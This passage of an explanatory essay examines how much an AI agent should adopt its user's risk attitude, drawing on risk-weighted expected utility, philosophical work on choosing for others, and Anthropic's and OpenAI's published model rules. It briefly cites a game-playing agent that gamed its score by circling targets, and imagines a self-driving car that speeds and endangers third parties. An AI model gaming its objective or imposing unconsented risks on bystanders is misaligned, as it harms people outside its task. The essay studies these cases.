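# How far an AI agent should defer to its user's risk choices

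## What deferring to a user's risk choices means

An AI agent is an AI system that can, and is allowed to, carry out complex actions with little supervision, such as buying a plane ticket rather than only suggesting a flight. Nearly everything an agent does can turn out well or badly, so someone has to decide how much risk it takes. The developer can set one level of risk for everyone or let each user choose. Users have good reason to want that choice, since the agent acts in their name and often with their money. But reckless users would get the same choice, and some of the risks they choose will fall on third parties, people who are neither the agent's user nor its developer.

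In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán ask, roughly, how developers should weigh a closer match with users, and happier users, against the chance that some of them misuse the result. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán wrote the paper at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, with Castro of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. OpenAI, which itself develops AI agents, funded the work through a grant for research into agentic AI systems. The three researchers conclude that developers should keep most of the control. Their reasoning starts from decision theory, the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen.

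### Risk attitudes

Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner out. Each can either try a popular new restaurant that takes no reservations or book a table at a mediocre one. Each thinks they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant, and each values dinner there more than twice as much as dinner at the mediocre one. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one.

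They agree on what the dinners are worth and on the odds, so they choose differently because of their risk attitudes. A person's risk attitude is how much weight they give to bad outcomes against good ones, apart from how likely or how valuable those outcomes are. To know where to send Kate, an AI assistant would need to know her risk attitude as well as how much she values each restaurant and her chances of getting a table at each.

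The standard theory of rational choice leaves no room for this. It gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it. To evaluate an action $A$, one takes its utility in each possible state of the world $S_i$, multiplies by the probability of that state, and adds up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(A \mid S_i)\,p(S_i)$$

The total is the action's expected utility, which is an average weighted by probability. Suppose dinner at the new restaurant is worth 10, dinner at the old one 4 and a wasted evening 0. Trying for the new one then has an expected utility of 5, which is more than 4, so under the theory both diners should try for it. A person who follows the theory is risk-neutral and cares only about the average. Kate is risk-averse, which means she will accept a somewhat lower average payoff to get the safer option. A risk-seeking person will accept a lower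 average to take the gamble.

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three bets that show how much the average leaves out, with payoffs in units of utility. In the first, a fair coin wins 10 or loses 1. In the second, a fair coin wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a draw from a million balls, one of which wins 5,499,999 while the rest lose 1. (Their main text rounds the prize to 5,500,000, and a footnote gives the exact figure.) All three bets average 4.5, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

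People can dislike such spread for different reasons. Some mind it only when they don't know the odds, so they would not object to any of these bets. Others disregard very small probabilities, so they see the lottery as just a way of losing 1. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on a third attitude, the wish to avoid the worst outcome even if that means giving up a chance at the best one, because experimenters have studied it most and because they expect it to matter in the decisions people will hand to agents.

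The philosopher Lara Buchak has given that attitude a formula, risk-weighted expected utility, which extends earlier work by John Quiggin. As she sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one first ranks the outcomes from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$. The worst outcome counts in full, since the person gets at least that much whatever happens. Each step up to a better outcome $x_k$ then counts according to $q_k$, the probability of doing at least that well, after a risk function $r$ has adjusted that probability:

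$$REU(A) = u(x_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} r(q_k)\,\bigl[u(x_k) - u(x_{k-1})\bigr]$$

A coin bet that wins 200 or loses 100 guarantees the bettor at least −100, with a 0.5 chance of 300 more. If $r$ leaves probabilities unchanged, the bet is worth −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, which is its expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. The bettor then declines, because declining is worth 0. The same function explains Kate's choice, since it makes the new restaurant worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, less than the certain 4.

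Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an exponent above 1 makes them smaller and the person risk-averse, while an exponent below 1 makes them larger and the person risk-seeking. Clatterbuck and colleagues reverse this in their appendix, although their own worked example squares the probability to get a risk-averse result. Buchak's encyclopedia entry confirms that a convex risk function, such as the square, belongs to someone who avoids risk. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak gives the example of an imaginary Rhoda, who squares her probabilities and values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25, half its average. A developer who coded Clatterbuck and colleagues' statement instead of their example would give every cautious user a risk-seeking agent.

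The size of the exponent matters as well as its direction. In the bet on 200 or −100, a person with an exponent below about 1.58 still accepts, so mild risk aversion changes nothing there. In the three bets that average 4.5, squaring the probabilities and taking their square root give very different orders of preference:

| Bet | Average | Value if r(p) = p² (risk-averse) | Value if r(p) = √p (risk-seeking) |
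|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: win 10 or lose 1 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 6.78 |
| Coin: win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001 | 4.5 | −499,998 | 414,220 |
| One in a million: win 5,499,999, otherwise lose 1 | 4.5 | −1.00 | 5,499 |

The risk-averse chooser accepts only the small coin bet. The risk-seeking chooser much prefers the million-unit coin toss to the other options, even though it has the same average payoff as the small bet and brings ruin half the time. Releasing an agent with that risk function would be alarming if someone else could bear the million-unit loss.

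An older way to represent caution is to build it into the utilities. If each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last, a person will turn down some gambles that offer more of the good on average, and the standard theory can accommodate that. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep risk attitudes separate, for a reason that matters in practice to anyone building an agent. They imagine a third diner, Tate, who is risk-neutral but dislikes the food at the new restaurant. Tate and Kate both book the old one. If the new restaurant began taking reservations, Kate would switch but Tate would not, and an agent that had learned only from their bookings could not have predicted that difference.

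A puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 supports the same conclusion. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. The second requires the reverse, so utilities alone cannot account for both. Adding a risk function that squares probabilities produces both preferences if $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million.

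Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to choose this way. Richard Pettigrew objects that people like Rhoda misjudge what their options are worth. Suppose she values a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each paying 100 or nothing, at 25 apiece, while a risk-neutral person values them at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors of Rhoda's two estimates sum to 6,250 and the other person's to 5,000. Buchak replies that this is a fault in a set of estimates, and that it does not lead Rhoda to pick an option that does worse than some alternative in every case. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) adapts the theory further. A developer need not wait for philosophers to agree, because even if risk neutrality were the only rational attitude, most users would not have it, and the developer would still have to decide whether to go along with them.

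### Choosing for somebody else

Doctors, trustees and financial advisers had to make a version of this decision long before AI agents did. The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022; published in *Philosophy Compass* in 2023) sorts the possible answers into three. One of her examples concerns a patient with a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. The first is certain to take two years off the patient's life. The second has a 10% chance of taking 18 years and otherwise takes none. The second is slightly better on average, with an expected loss of 1.8 years, but many people would give up the extra 0.2 years to avoid the risk of losing 18. Suppose the patient is one of them, and someone else has to choose the treatment.

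On the *permissive* view, the chooser may apply any rationally permissible risk attitude, including their own, so they may choose either treatment. On the *required* view, everyone must apply the same attitude when choosing for others, regardless of their own attitude or the patient's. If that attitude is risk neutrality, the patient gets the second treatment; if it is the most cautious reasonable attitude, the patient gets the first. On the *deferential* view, the chooser applies the patient's attitude, or a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out, and the patient gets the first treatment because the patient would have picked it.

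Luc Bovens defends a permissive position: someone who will feel responsible for a disaster may reasonably choose more cautiously for another person than that person would. Thoma replies that if the risk attitude really is the chooser's prerogative, it is unclear why the chooser may be more cautious but not more daring. Buchak holds that we should defer to the person's attitude when we know it and are otherwise required to assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. Ordinary practice does not decide between these views. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu in which people's predictions of what others would choose bore little relation to what they then chose for them. The debate continues, and Buchak (2026) presented a principle meant to cover both known and unknown attitudes at a conference in July.

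Much of the disagreement is about what a risk attitude is. If an adviser secretly stakes a cautious saver's whole retirement fund on a wild bet and wins, leaving the saver slightly richer than a safe investment would have, whether the saver has lost anything depends on why the saver is cautious. If caution is only a way of getting money, which philosophers call an instrumental attitude, the saver has lost nothing. But if the saver also cares about not having the fund put in danger, which they call an intrinsic attitude, the saver has lost something that the winnings do not restore.

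In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma argues that the usual reasons for respecting people's values extend readily to intrinsic risk attitudes but much less clearly to instrumental ones. She compares an instrumental attitude to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical heads of lettuce, where handing over the right one does the shopper no wrong. Risk attitudes may well be more than a habit like this, since caution can be part of how people see themselves, though even a cautious person might be content with a bolder representative. Real users probably have both kinds of attitude, which are hard to tell apart from the outside.

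An AI agent defers to its user on risk when it adopts the user's risk attitude instead of one the developer has chosen. Clatterbuck and colleagues build two models around this choice. In one, a *proxy agent* represents its user, as a press officer or an executor represents a client, and its job is to act as the user would have acted. It therefore copies the user's risk attitude, which counts as valuable in itself under this model. This requires calibration, in which a person or a learning process finds out the user's attitude and adjusts the agent to match. The better the match, the more control the user has over the agent and the better they can predict its actions from their own inclinations.

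An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to produce good results, and its risk attitude matters only so far as it helps do that. The developer sets that attitude or limits it tightly, following the permissive or the required view. Users still have some say, because the developer can offer several versions and publish how each has performed. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to the menu of funds in a workplace retirement plan. In a comparison from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio holds 30% in stocks and an aggressive one 80%, and their largest losses from 1970 to 2014 were 14.0% and 44.4% respectively. A saver can choose either one knowing these figures, but can't choose a portfolio made up entirely of stocks, because the experts didn't include one. Intermediate designs are also possible, and Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven steps from full user control to none.

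Thoma (2022) discusses an earlier version of the same choice in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a chapter on autonomous systems. She asks whether such a system decides on behalf of its individual user or on behalf of the designer or regulator who governs thousands of copies at once. The answer changes what counts as a sensible risk. Her example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many human coordinators would take the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks that neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer has to settle a hundred such cases at once. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. To the designer,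 caution therefore looks like losing about fifty lives on average.

So a risk-averse user and a risk-neutral developer can disagree without either being confused, and a proxy agent and a tool would act differently even if everyone involved meant well. But the designer's argument works only if the hundred cases are independent, as Thoma stipulates. Rescues in different places may be independent, but when a hundred thousand copies of one investing agent all buy the same asset on the same morning, their outcomes are not, and having many copies does not smooth out the losses.

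Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the off-the-shelf tool, mainly because some users would choose reckless agents and because the most reliable information about people's risk attitudes is too coarse for fine calibration. They allow that better learning methods could weaken the second reason.

### Reckless use, malice and misbehaviour

This argument depends heavily on the word "reckless." In law, a driver who knows the brakes are bad and sets off anyway is reckless, while one who has never had them checked is negligent. Reckless use of an agent, as meant here, covers both kinds of conduct. It means using the agent to take risks that expose people to unreasonable danger, without necessarily intending any harm. It is hard to say in general where "unreasonable" begins. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that driving 30 miles an hour over the limit is plainly reckless, but they ask whether 15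 over is too, and they decline to offer a rule for every kind of agent.

Malicious users pose a different problem from reckless ones, although Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss both as misuse. Someone who asks an AI system for help with a biological weapon wants the harm to happen, whereas a reckless user wants to arrive on time or get rich and would be glad if nobody got hurt. A natural remedy for recklessness is a risk limit, a bound that the developer sets on how risky an action the agent will take whatever the user wants. Risk limits do little against malice, because a poisoner can be risk-averse and prefer the plan least likely to fail. An agent that shared this caution would be more useful to the poisoner, so to stop such a person it has to refuse to help with the goal itself.

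Sometimes an agent creates a danger that its user never chose. A program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, circled through targets along the way to run up its score instead of finishing the course. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a case closer to risk attitudes, in which a self-driving car has a passenger who is extremely averse to being late. The car calculates that going 30 miles an hour over the limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, so it speeds. It has matched the passenger's caution about lateness while endangering everyone on the road. If the passenger had told the car to speed, the same journey would have been reckless use. Here the fault lies in the agent, which applied an attitude about one kind of loss to a decision about another, and a rule against reckless users would not have prevented that.

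Even an extreme gamble is not always reckless use. An agent that puts all its user's savings into lottery tickets is about as risk-seeking as an agent can be, but how strongly the developer should object depends partly on whether anyone else was relying on the money.

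## First, work out who bears the risk

The same agent might book a table, invest money and drive a car, and its mistakes would harm different people in each case. So a developer can begin by asking, for each of the agent's tasks, who loses if it goes badly. It may be only the user, who chose the setting and accepted its risks. It may be other identifiable people, such as the recipient of an email or the cyclist in the next lane. Or the loss may spread across society, to people nobody could list in advance. Clatterbuck and colleagues give examples ranging from a botched dinner reservation, which harms only the user, to an agent distributing power on an electric grid, whose choices affect millions.

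### One bold setting in four tasks

Suppose a user gives the agent the risk-seeking square-root function from the earlier bets, so that a one-in-four chance of success counts as one in two. Rare disasters then look less likely than they are. If the worst outcome has a small probability $\varepsilon$, the agent gives it a weight of

$$1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

which is about half the weight it would have in an ordinary average. The figures below are invented, and they treat money and minutes as utility, but they show what this setting does in four different jobs.

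| Task | Careful option | Bold option | Gain from boldness, on average | Gain as the bold agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing $10,000 of one's own savings | Keep the $10,000 | A 1 in 4 chance of $30,000, otherwise nothing | −$2,500 | +$5,000 |
| Emailing a client who owes $3,000 | Accept an offer of $1,000 | Accuse the client's bookkeeper of fraud, copying in her boss: a 1 in 4 chance of $3,000, otherwise nothing | −$250 | +$500 |
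| Driving to work | Keep to the speed limit | Speed: save 10 minutes, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash as bad as losing 1.5 million minutes | −5 minutes | +2.5 minutes |
| Running part of a power grid | Keep a reserve plant ready for $100,000 a day | Shut it down, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a blackout costing $150 million | −$50,000 | +$25,000 |

In every row, the careful option is better on average, but the bold agent rejects it. The investor will lose everything three times out of four, but it was their own money and they asked for a bold agent. In the email case, the bookkeeper may lose her job whether or not the client pays, and her loss isn't counted in the average. In the car, the passenger shares the danger with everyone else on the road. On the grid, the gamble will probably succeed on any given day, but if the days are independent, the chance of at least one blackout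 in a year is about 31%. The company running the grid keeps the savings, while homes and hospitals lose power in a blackout.

When a loss would fall on someone else, the agent can go wrong in two ways. It may leave that person's loss out, as it did with the bookkeeper. Or it may count the loss in full but give too little weight to the chance of it happening, because its user is willing to take risks. A self-driving car could value a cyclist's life correctly and still halve the weight it gives to the chance of killing the cyclist. Teaching the agent to care about third parties therefore solves only part of the problem, since the cyclist never adopted the passenger's attitude to risk.

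Who bears the risk depends more on the action than on the product. An email assistant puts nobody in danger when it moves a lunch date, for example. The answer can also change as more people use the agent. One investor's bold choices are a private matter, but Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a large number of agents much more risk-seeking than the average person could drive up prices and force others to take risks they dislike to compete. They compare this to Chicago traffic, which sometimes moves 20 miles an hour over the limit, so cautious drivers have to speed to keep up.

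### When only the user can lose

The case for deference is strongest with the investor. People differ in what they want from their money and how much worry they will put up with to get it, and a developer who has never met them is badly placed to correct them. Overruling them for their own good would be paternalism, which Clatterbuck and colleagues, following Dworkin, describe as interfering with someone's capacity to set and pursue their own ends, without their consent, in the belief that it will benefit them. On this account, there is a reason not to override a user's risk attitude even if that attitude is only a means of making money, though a sufficiently extreme case could outweigh it. The paper also quotes the economists Harrison and Ross, who say that worry about paternalism is the main reason welfare economists usually judge people's welfare by their actual choices rather than by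 expected utility.

One reply is that people often choose a level of risk without knowing how it will affect them. Many would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, yet would accept a hundred such tosses. Each toss gains $125 on average, so a hundred gain $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. (Clatterbuck and colleagues give the average gain per toss as $250, which is twice the correct figure.) A cautious user who approves an agent's decisions one at a time could turn down every toss, even though they would have accepted all hundred together.

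A second reply is that the user's risk choices also affect their older self, who has no say in them and in that respect resembles a third party. In the Schwab comparison of retirement portfolios, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one. A young saver who chose the conservative portfolio would have cost their older self about half a million dollars, and one who staked everything on a single stock might have cost their older self even more.

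But on its own, this argument would justify far too much interference. Nearly every important choice, such as whom to marry or whether to have children, binds a later self, and few people want a software company to take the later self's side. The young saver also has ordinary reasons to care about being poor at 70, but no such personal stake in the cyclist's safety.

Both replies are good reasons to show users where a setting leads over many years and decisions, but weaker reasons to overrule someone who has seen those results and still wants the gamble. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether a developer could responsibly offer an assistant that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets. Their hesitation seems right, because a person who loses everything can't learn from the mistake. Deference also assumes that the user is able to consent. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec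 with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

### When other people have not agreed

In Buchak's carpool example, the driver discovers that the seatbelts in the back don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but may stop to fix the belts without asking, even if the passengers would all have preferred to ride unbelted and arrive on time. Buchak uses the case to argue for caution when we don't know what risks people would accept. It also shows that a user's own willingness to take a risk settles little when others share that risk, since a driver who is happy to travel without a belt can accept the danger only for themselves.

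Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also harm people. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client deprives the client of a chance at higher returns, and the client can fairly complain. The objection is a good one when the person exposed to the loss would also get the gain. It does not help the freelancer or the speeding passenger, because caution deprives the people they put at risk of nothing. The bookkeeper gets no share of the $3,000, and the cyclist does not get to work any earlier.

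Still, a developer can't require consent from everyone an agent might hurt. Every car journey puts strangers at some risk without their consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, proposes instead that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving can pass this test. The cyclist sometimes takes a taxi and depends on lorries for food, and speed limits roughly cap the danger drivers may impose on one another. A car that speeds because its passenger is bold exceeds that cap.

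An AI agent that runs a power grid can't ask every customer how much risk to take, so accountable public bodies should decide how much spare capacity to hold. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but may have little democratic control over AI agents that make the same kind of decision. The grid agent's settings should not reflect its operator's personal attitude to risk, just as an air traffic controller's love of gambling should not affect how far apart aircraft are kept.

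Human professionals already work under rules of this sort, and the rules vary with the job. A personal assistant mostly does what the client wants, on terms they have agreed. Lawyers also speak for their clients, but they answer to a professional code. Doctors have even more independence. A doctor does not have to order every possible test for a very anxious patient, and may decline to perform a risky operation on a daring patient. A financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but, as Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, does not have to carry out the plan either. The adviser can also end the relationship.

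An agent that refuses to place a wild bet leaves the user free to place it by hand, so a refusal interferes with the user much less than a ban would. How much less depends on the user's alternatives. A client whose financial adviser declines can find another adviser. But if a few companies supply nearly all the agents and they all refuse the same trades, or if a self-driving car has no steering wheel, declining to help comes close to preventing the action. Developers therefore have more reason to go along with gambles that endanger only the user as their products become harder to do without. This does not apply to gambles with other people's safety, because there the refusal is meant to prevent the action.

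### Dependants, insurers and the passenger who hates being late

Some tasks are harder to classify. The saver who buys lottery tickets may have children, who can't consent and will suffer if the money is lost. But parents often take financial risks on their children's behalf, by starting businesses or mortgaging the house, and law and custom leave most of these decisions to them. An agent that refused every gamble by a parent would be stricter than most banks, and it would have to question users about their families. It is more practical to draw the line by ownership. If the money is in a joint account, a trust or an employer's budget, someone else has a definite claim to it, and the agent can often ask that person. If the money is wholly the user's own, the dependants still have a real interest in it, but the developer will rarely know enough to act on that interest, except perhaps by making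 the agent slower to risk the last of anyone's savings.

Insurance can make an agent reckless even without a bold risk setting. Suppose an agent accepts delivery jobs for the owner of a $20,000 van. A job over a flooded road pays $600 and carries a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the van, so the expected damage is $1,000, more than the job pays. But the owner is insured and pays only the first $500 of any loss, so her expected loss is $25. A risk-neutral agent that counts only its owner's money will take the job for an expected gain of $575, even though the owner and insurer together expect to lose $400.

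Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer agreed to cover losses, but it set its price assuming ordinary driving, and other customers will eventually pay through their premiums. The developer has to make the agent count the whole loss, whoever pays for it, because limiting how risk-seeking the agent can be would not help.

The passenger who is terrified of being late is the hardest case, because the user's caution itself seems to cause the danger. Suppose the car has an 80% chance of arriving on time if it keeps to the speed limit and a 95% chance if it speeds, and that arriving on time scores 100 and arriving late scores 0. A risk-neutral car values speeding at 95 and keeping to the limit at 80, a difference of 15. A car that copies a cautious passenger by squaring the probabilities values them at 90.25 and 64, a difference of 26.25. Caution makes speeding more attractive here because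 lateness is the worst outcome the car considers.

If the list also includes a crash, and speeding adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of one, the crash becomes the worst outcome. Squaring the probabilities roughly doubles its weight. A risk-neutral car would refuse to speed if it scored a crash as worse than about −1.5 million. The cautious car would refuse at about −1.3 million, so it is slightly less willing to speed than the neutral one. The passenger's caution was harmless once the car applied it to everything that might happen. The car was dangerous because its list of outcomes was too short, and the remedy is to lengthen the list or forbid speeding outright.

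Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a speeding car probably fails its passenger too, since the passenger's deepest preferences are likely to include not getting hurt. That is true of a head-on collision, but less true when a heavy car with airbags hits a pedestrian at 50 miles an hour, because the passenger is less likely to be hurt. A car designed to serve only its passenger's deeper preferences would therefore still protect the passenger rather than the pedestrian. Everyday tasks can raise milder versions of the problem. An assistant whose user dreads missing a flight could reserve seats on three flights and cancel two at the last minute, which is very safe for the user but leaves other travellers without seats.

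### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published rules that bear on these questions. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution, dated 21 January 2026, to help train its AI model, Claude. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026. Both documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals, and OpenAI (2025) said in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025 that its models in use did not yet fully reflect it.

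Anthropic and OpenAI take similar positions on risks that users take only with their own welfare. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that when someone wants help with a legal activity that would be dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and "generally err on the side of their autonomy." OpenAI bases its position on a more general principle about what users want, which Mowshowitz (2026) sums up in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He quotes a passage from the new version about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point and help the user reflect, but it must not guess what the user would decide after reflecting and act as though they had already decided it.

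The angry email is an awkward example for a rule about respecting users' choices, because it also affects the recipient. The passage mentions only the sender's possible regret. That is a good reason to ask before sending, but the recipient may have a stronger objection to the email than the sender.

Anthropic's document deals with third parties more directly. When a request might do harm, Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider, among other things, how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. The last consideration is nearly the same as the sorting described above. They also hold Claude more responsible for harm it causes unprompted than for harm it causes on instruction, just as a financial adviser is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for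 doing so at the client's request. The comparison fits the investor's savings well but is less helpful for the speeding car, because the passenger's instruction does nothing to excuse the danger to the cyclist.

The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids. But an operator who runs a grid with too little in reserve is not attacking it, so Claude would have to weigh the harms in that case.

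For OpenAI, minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The firmest rules are "root" rules, which neither businesses nor users can change. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, these mostly forbade conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, physically harm people directly, break the law or undermine the order of authority among instructions. Mowshowitz, who thinks the change is a bad one, reports that the new version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on breaking the law and exposing private information. Under the 2025 version, the model was also supposed to default to inaction when two root rules conflicted. That is sensible for an email, which can wait, but doing nothing on a power grid may cause a blackout if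 demand is rising.

Businesses and users can change many of the other rules. Anthropic sets the outer bounds for Claude, businesses that build products on it can adjust its behaviour within those bounds, and users can adjust it further as far as the business allows. A brokerage could therefore forbid risky trades, and its customers could not undo that. Claude should also scrutinize requests to loosen a restriction more than requests to be more careful, so users can make it more cautious more easily than they can make it less so.

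OpenAI gives its root rules the most authority, followed by its system rules, instructions from developers (here, the businesses building on its models), and instructions from users. A user-level default gives way only when someone with authority explicitly overrides it, whereas hints from the context can override a guideline. Mowshowitz finds this order essentially unchanged in the new version. OpenAI has applied the same idea to its continuously running agents, called dots. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give the agents their goals and define what the agents may do on their own.

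Both orders of authority rank instructions by who gives them, not by who bears the harm if they go wrong. The October 2026 Model Spec, for example, changed the instruction to control and communicate an action's side effects from a root rule to a user-level default, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus, when asked, said it made no practical difference given what users could already do. A user is entitled to accept side effects on their own files, but many side effects harm other people. The higher rules still rule out a car that breaks the law, so the change matters most for lawful actions that do less serious harm to others, such as an email that humiliates a colleague.

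## Estimate what users gain from deference

Copying a user's attitude to risk takes effort and means giving up some of the control that could protect other people, so a developer should ask what the user gets in return. Clatterbuck and colleagues give three reasons to expect users to benefit.

One benefit of deference is that the assistant represents its user faithfully. An assistant that answers email in its user's name, perhaps without telling anyone that it is software, speaks for that person. If the user never haggles but the assistant threatens to walk away from every deal, the people it writes to get a false picture of the user, even if the haggling gets better terms.

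Some people also value their way of taking risks for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine Pat, who gets to the airport three hours before a flight, and Matt, who gets there one hour before. Suppose Pat hates airports and missed flights as much as Matt does. Pat still seems to mind the waiting less, because it is the safe choice. An agent that cut Pat's three hours to one would take that comfort away, even if Pat caught the plane.

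The last reason is that a mismatch can breed distrust and frustration. Immanuel Kant supposedly kept such regular habits that a neighbour could set a clock by them. If Kant skipped his routine, the neighbour might be disappointed but could hardly feel betrayed. People do feel betrayed when a scheduling app fails, because its makers know that users are counting on it. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that competence depends partly on the user, so an agent that keeps taking bets its user would refuse is not competent for that user, however good its average results.

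Deference could affect many users. In Holt and Laury's (2002) lottery experiments, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% risk-neutral and 6–15% risk-seeking, depending on the condition. A risk-neutral agent would share the risk attitude of fewer than a third of them. Many of the others would still often make the same choices as the agent, since mild caution changes few decisions.

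### The adviser who gambled and won

The adviser described earlier, who secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement fund and wins, illustrates the second reason. Suppose a safe investment would leave the client with $105,000, but the adviser takes a bet with a 90% chance of $120,000 and a 10% chance of nothing. The bet is worth $108,000 on average, so a risk-neutral adviser has a reason to take it. A client who squares the probability of winning values it at 0.81 × $120,000 = $97,200 (treating money as utility), $7,800 less than the safe investment.

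Even if the client's caution was purely instrumental, the adviser picked an option that the client, before the result came in, would have valued at $7,800 less than the safe one. A defender of the instrumental view can reply that the $7,800 only reflects a disagreement about how best to get the money. That reply is fairly strong for a long run of small bets, like the hundred coin tosses earlier, but much weaker for a retirement fund, which the client can lose only once.

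If the caution was intrinsic, what the client has lost depends on why they dislike risk. A client who dislikes the worry loses nothing until they find out about the bet. But if caution is part of who the client is, the adviser has acted against it even if the client never learns of the bet.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also distinguish depriving a client of something from wronging them. On either view, the adviser may have wronged the client by acting without informed consent. A developer can avoid that wrong without copying anyone's risk attitude, by telling users how much risk the agent takes and getting their agreement first. Much of what seems bad in the case is the adviser's secrecy, so it supports deference less than it appears to.

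### The cautious saver's smaller pension

Gabriel and colleagues (2024) define an assistant as aligned with its user if it benefits the user when asked and in the way the user expects. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from this definition, which requires benefit, control and predictability, and point out that an agent may have to give up some of one to provide more of another.

A saver who tells an agent to avoid risk and approves only government bonds, year after year, has full control and always knows what the agent will buy next. But the saver will probably end up with a smaller pension, judging by the Schwab portfolios.

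The saver may also fear both a fall in the fund this year and poverty at 70. Buying bonds eases the first fear but makes poverty at 70 more likely. An agent told to defer to the saver's attitude would still have to decide which fear to act on.

Predictability is similarly ambiguous, because a user can know what an agent will do without knowing how things will turn out. The user may have either kind of knowledge even if the agent doesn't match their risk attitude. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* reports an experiment in which people worked with several agents in real time. They trusted the more predictable of two highly reliable agents much more (by 0.86 standard deviations), but predictability made no significant difference to trust when both agents were unreliable. A developer whose agent is already reliable could therefore gain some trust by making it behave consistently, whatever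 its risk attitude.

People don't trade control for results at a fixed rate. Gabi Schaap ran three experiments in which 841 participants chose between human and algorithmic agents for financial and romantic decisions. Participants cared about both control and benefit, but how much they cared about each depended on the kind of decision.

### What a mismatch costs in money

Investing offers the best chance of quantifying the gain. In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) sorted 1,000 people in the UK into five risk groups by their choice among lotteries. Of these, 742 then invested £50 of experimental money over ten weeks. Some invested alone, some received advice fitted to their risk group, and the rest had an algorithm that carried out the fitted advice unless they overrode it.

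The offer of help did not make people more likely to join. But by the tenth week, 39% of those investing alone had put everything into the safe, cash-like asset, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose algorithm invested for them by default. The default group's investments were worth almost £7.50 more than the unaided group's, after adjusting for each person's caution.

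That £7.50 does not isolate the value of deference. The algorithm also spread money across assets, rebalanced it each week and avoided an asset that was worse than a mix of the others in every case. An agent with any sensible risk attitude could have done those things. Lambrecht and colleagues compared help matched to a person's risk attitude with no help, and did not test advice meant for someone with a different attitude.

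Their published payoffs do allow a rough calculation of what such advice would have cost. From the fourth week, the best risky mix returned 145% of the stake with a probability of two-thirds and 10% otherwise, while the safe asset always returned 90%. The algorithm put 11% of a fairly cautious person's money into the risky mix, 24% for the middle group and 81% for a fairly bold person. The experimenters represented caution by giving each extra pound less utility than the last. For the cautious group, the utility of a sum is minus one divided by that sum, so the certain amount worth as much to them as a gamble is

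$$CE = \frac{1}{\dfrac{2/3}{\text{good result}} + \dfrac{1/3}{\text{bad result}}}$$

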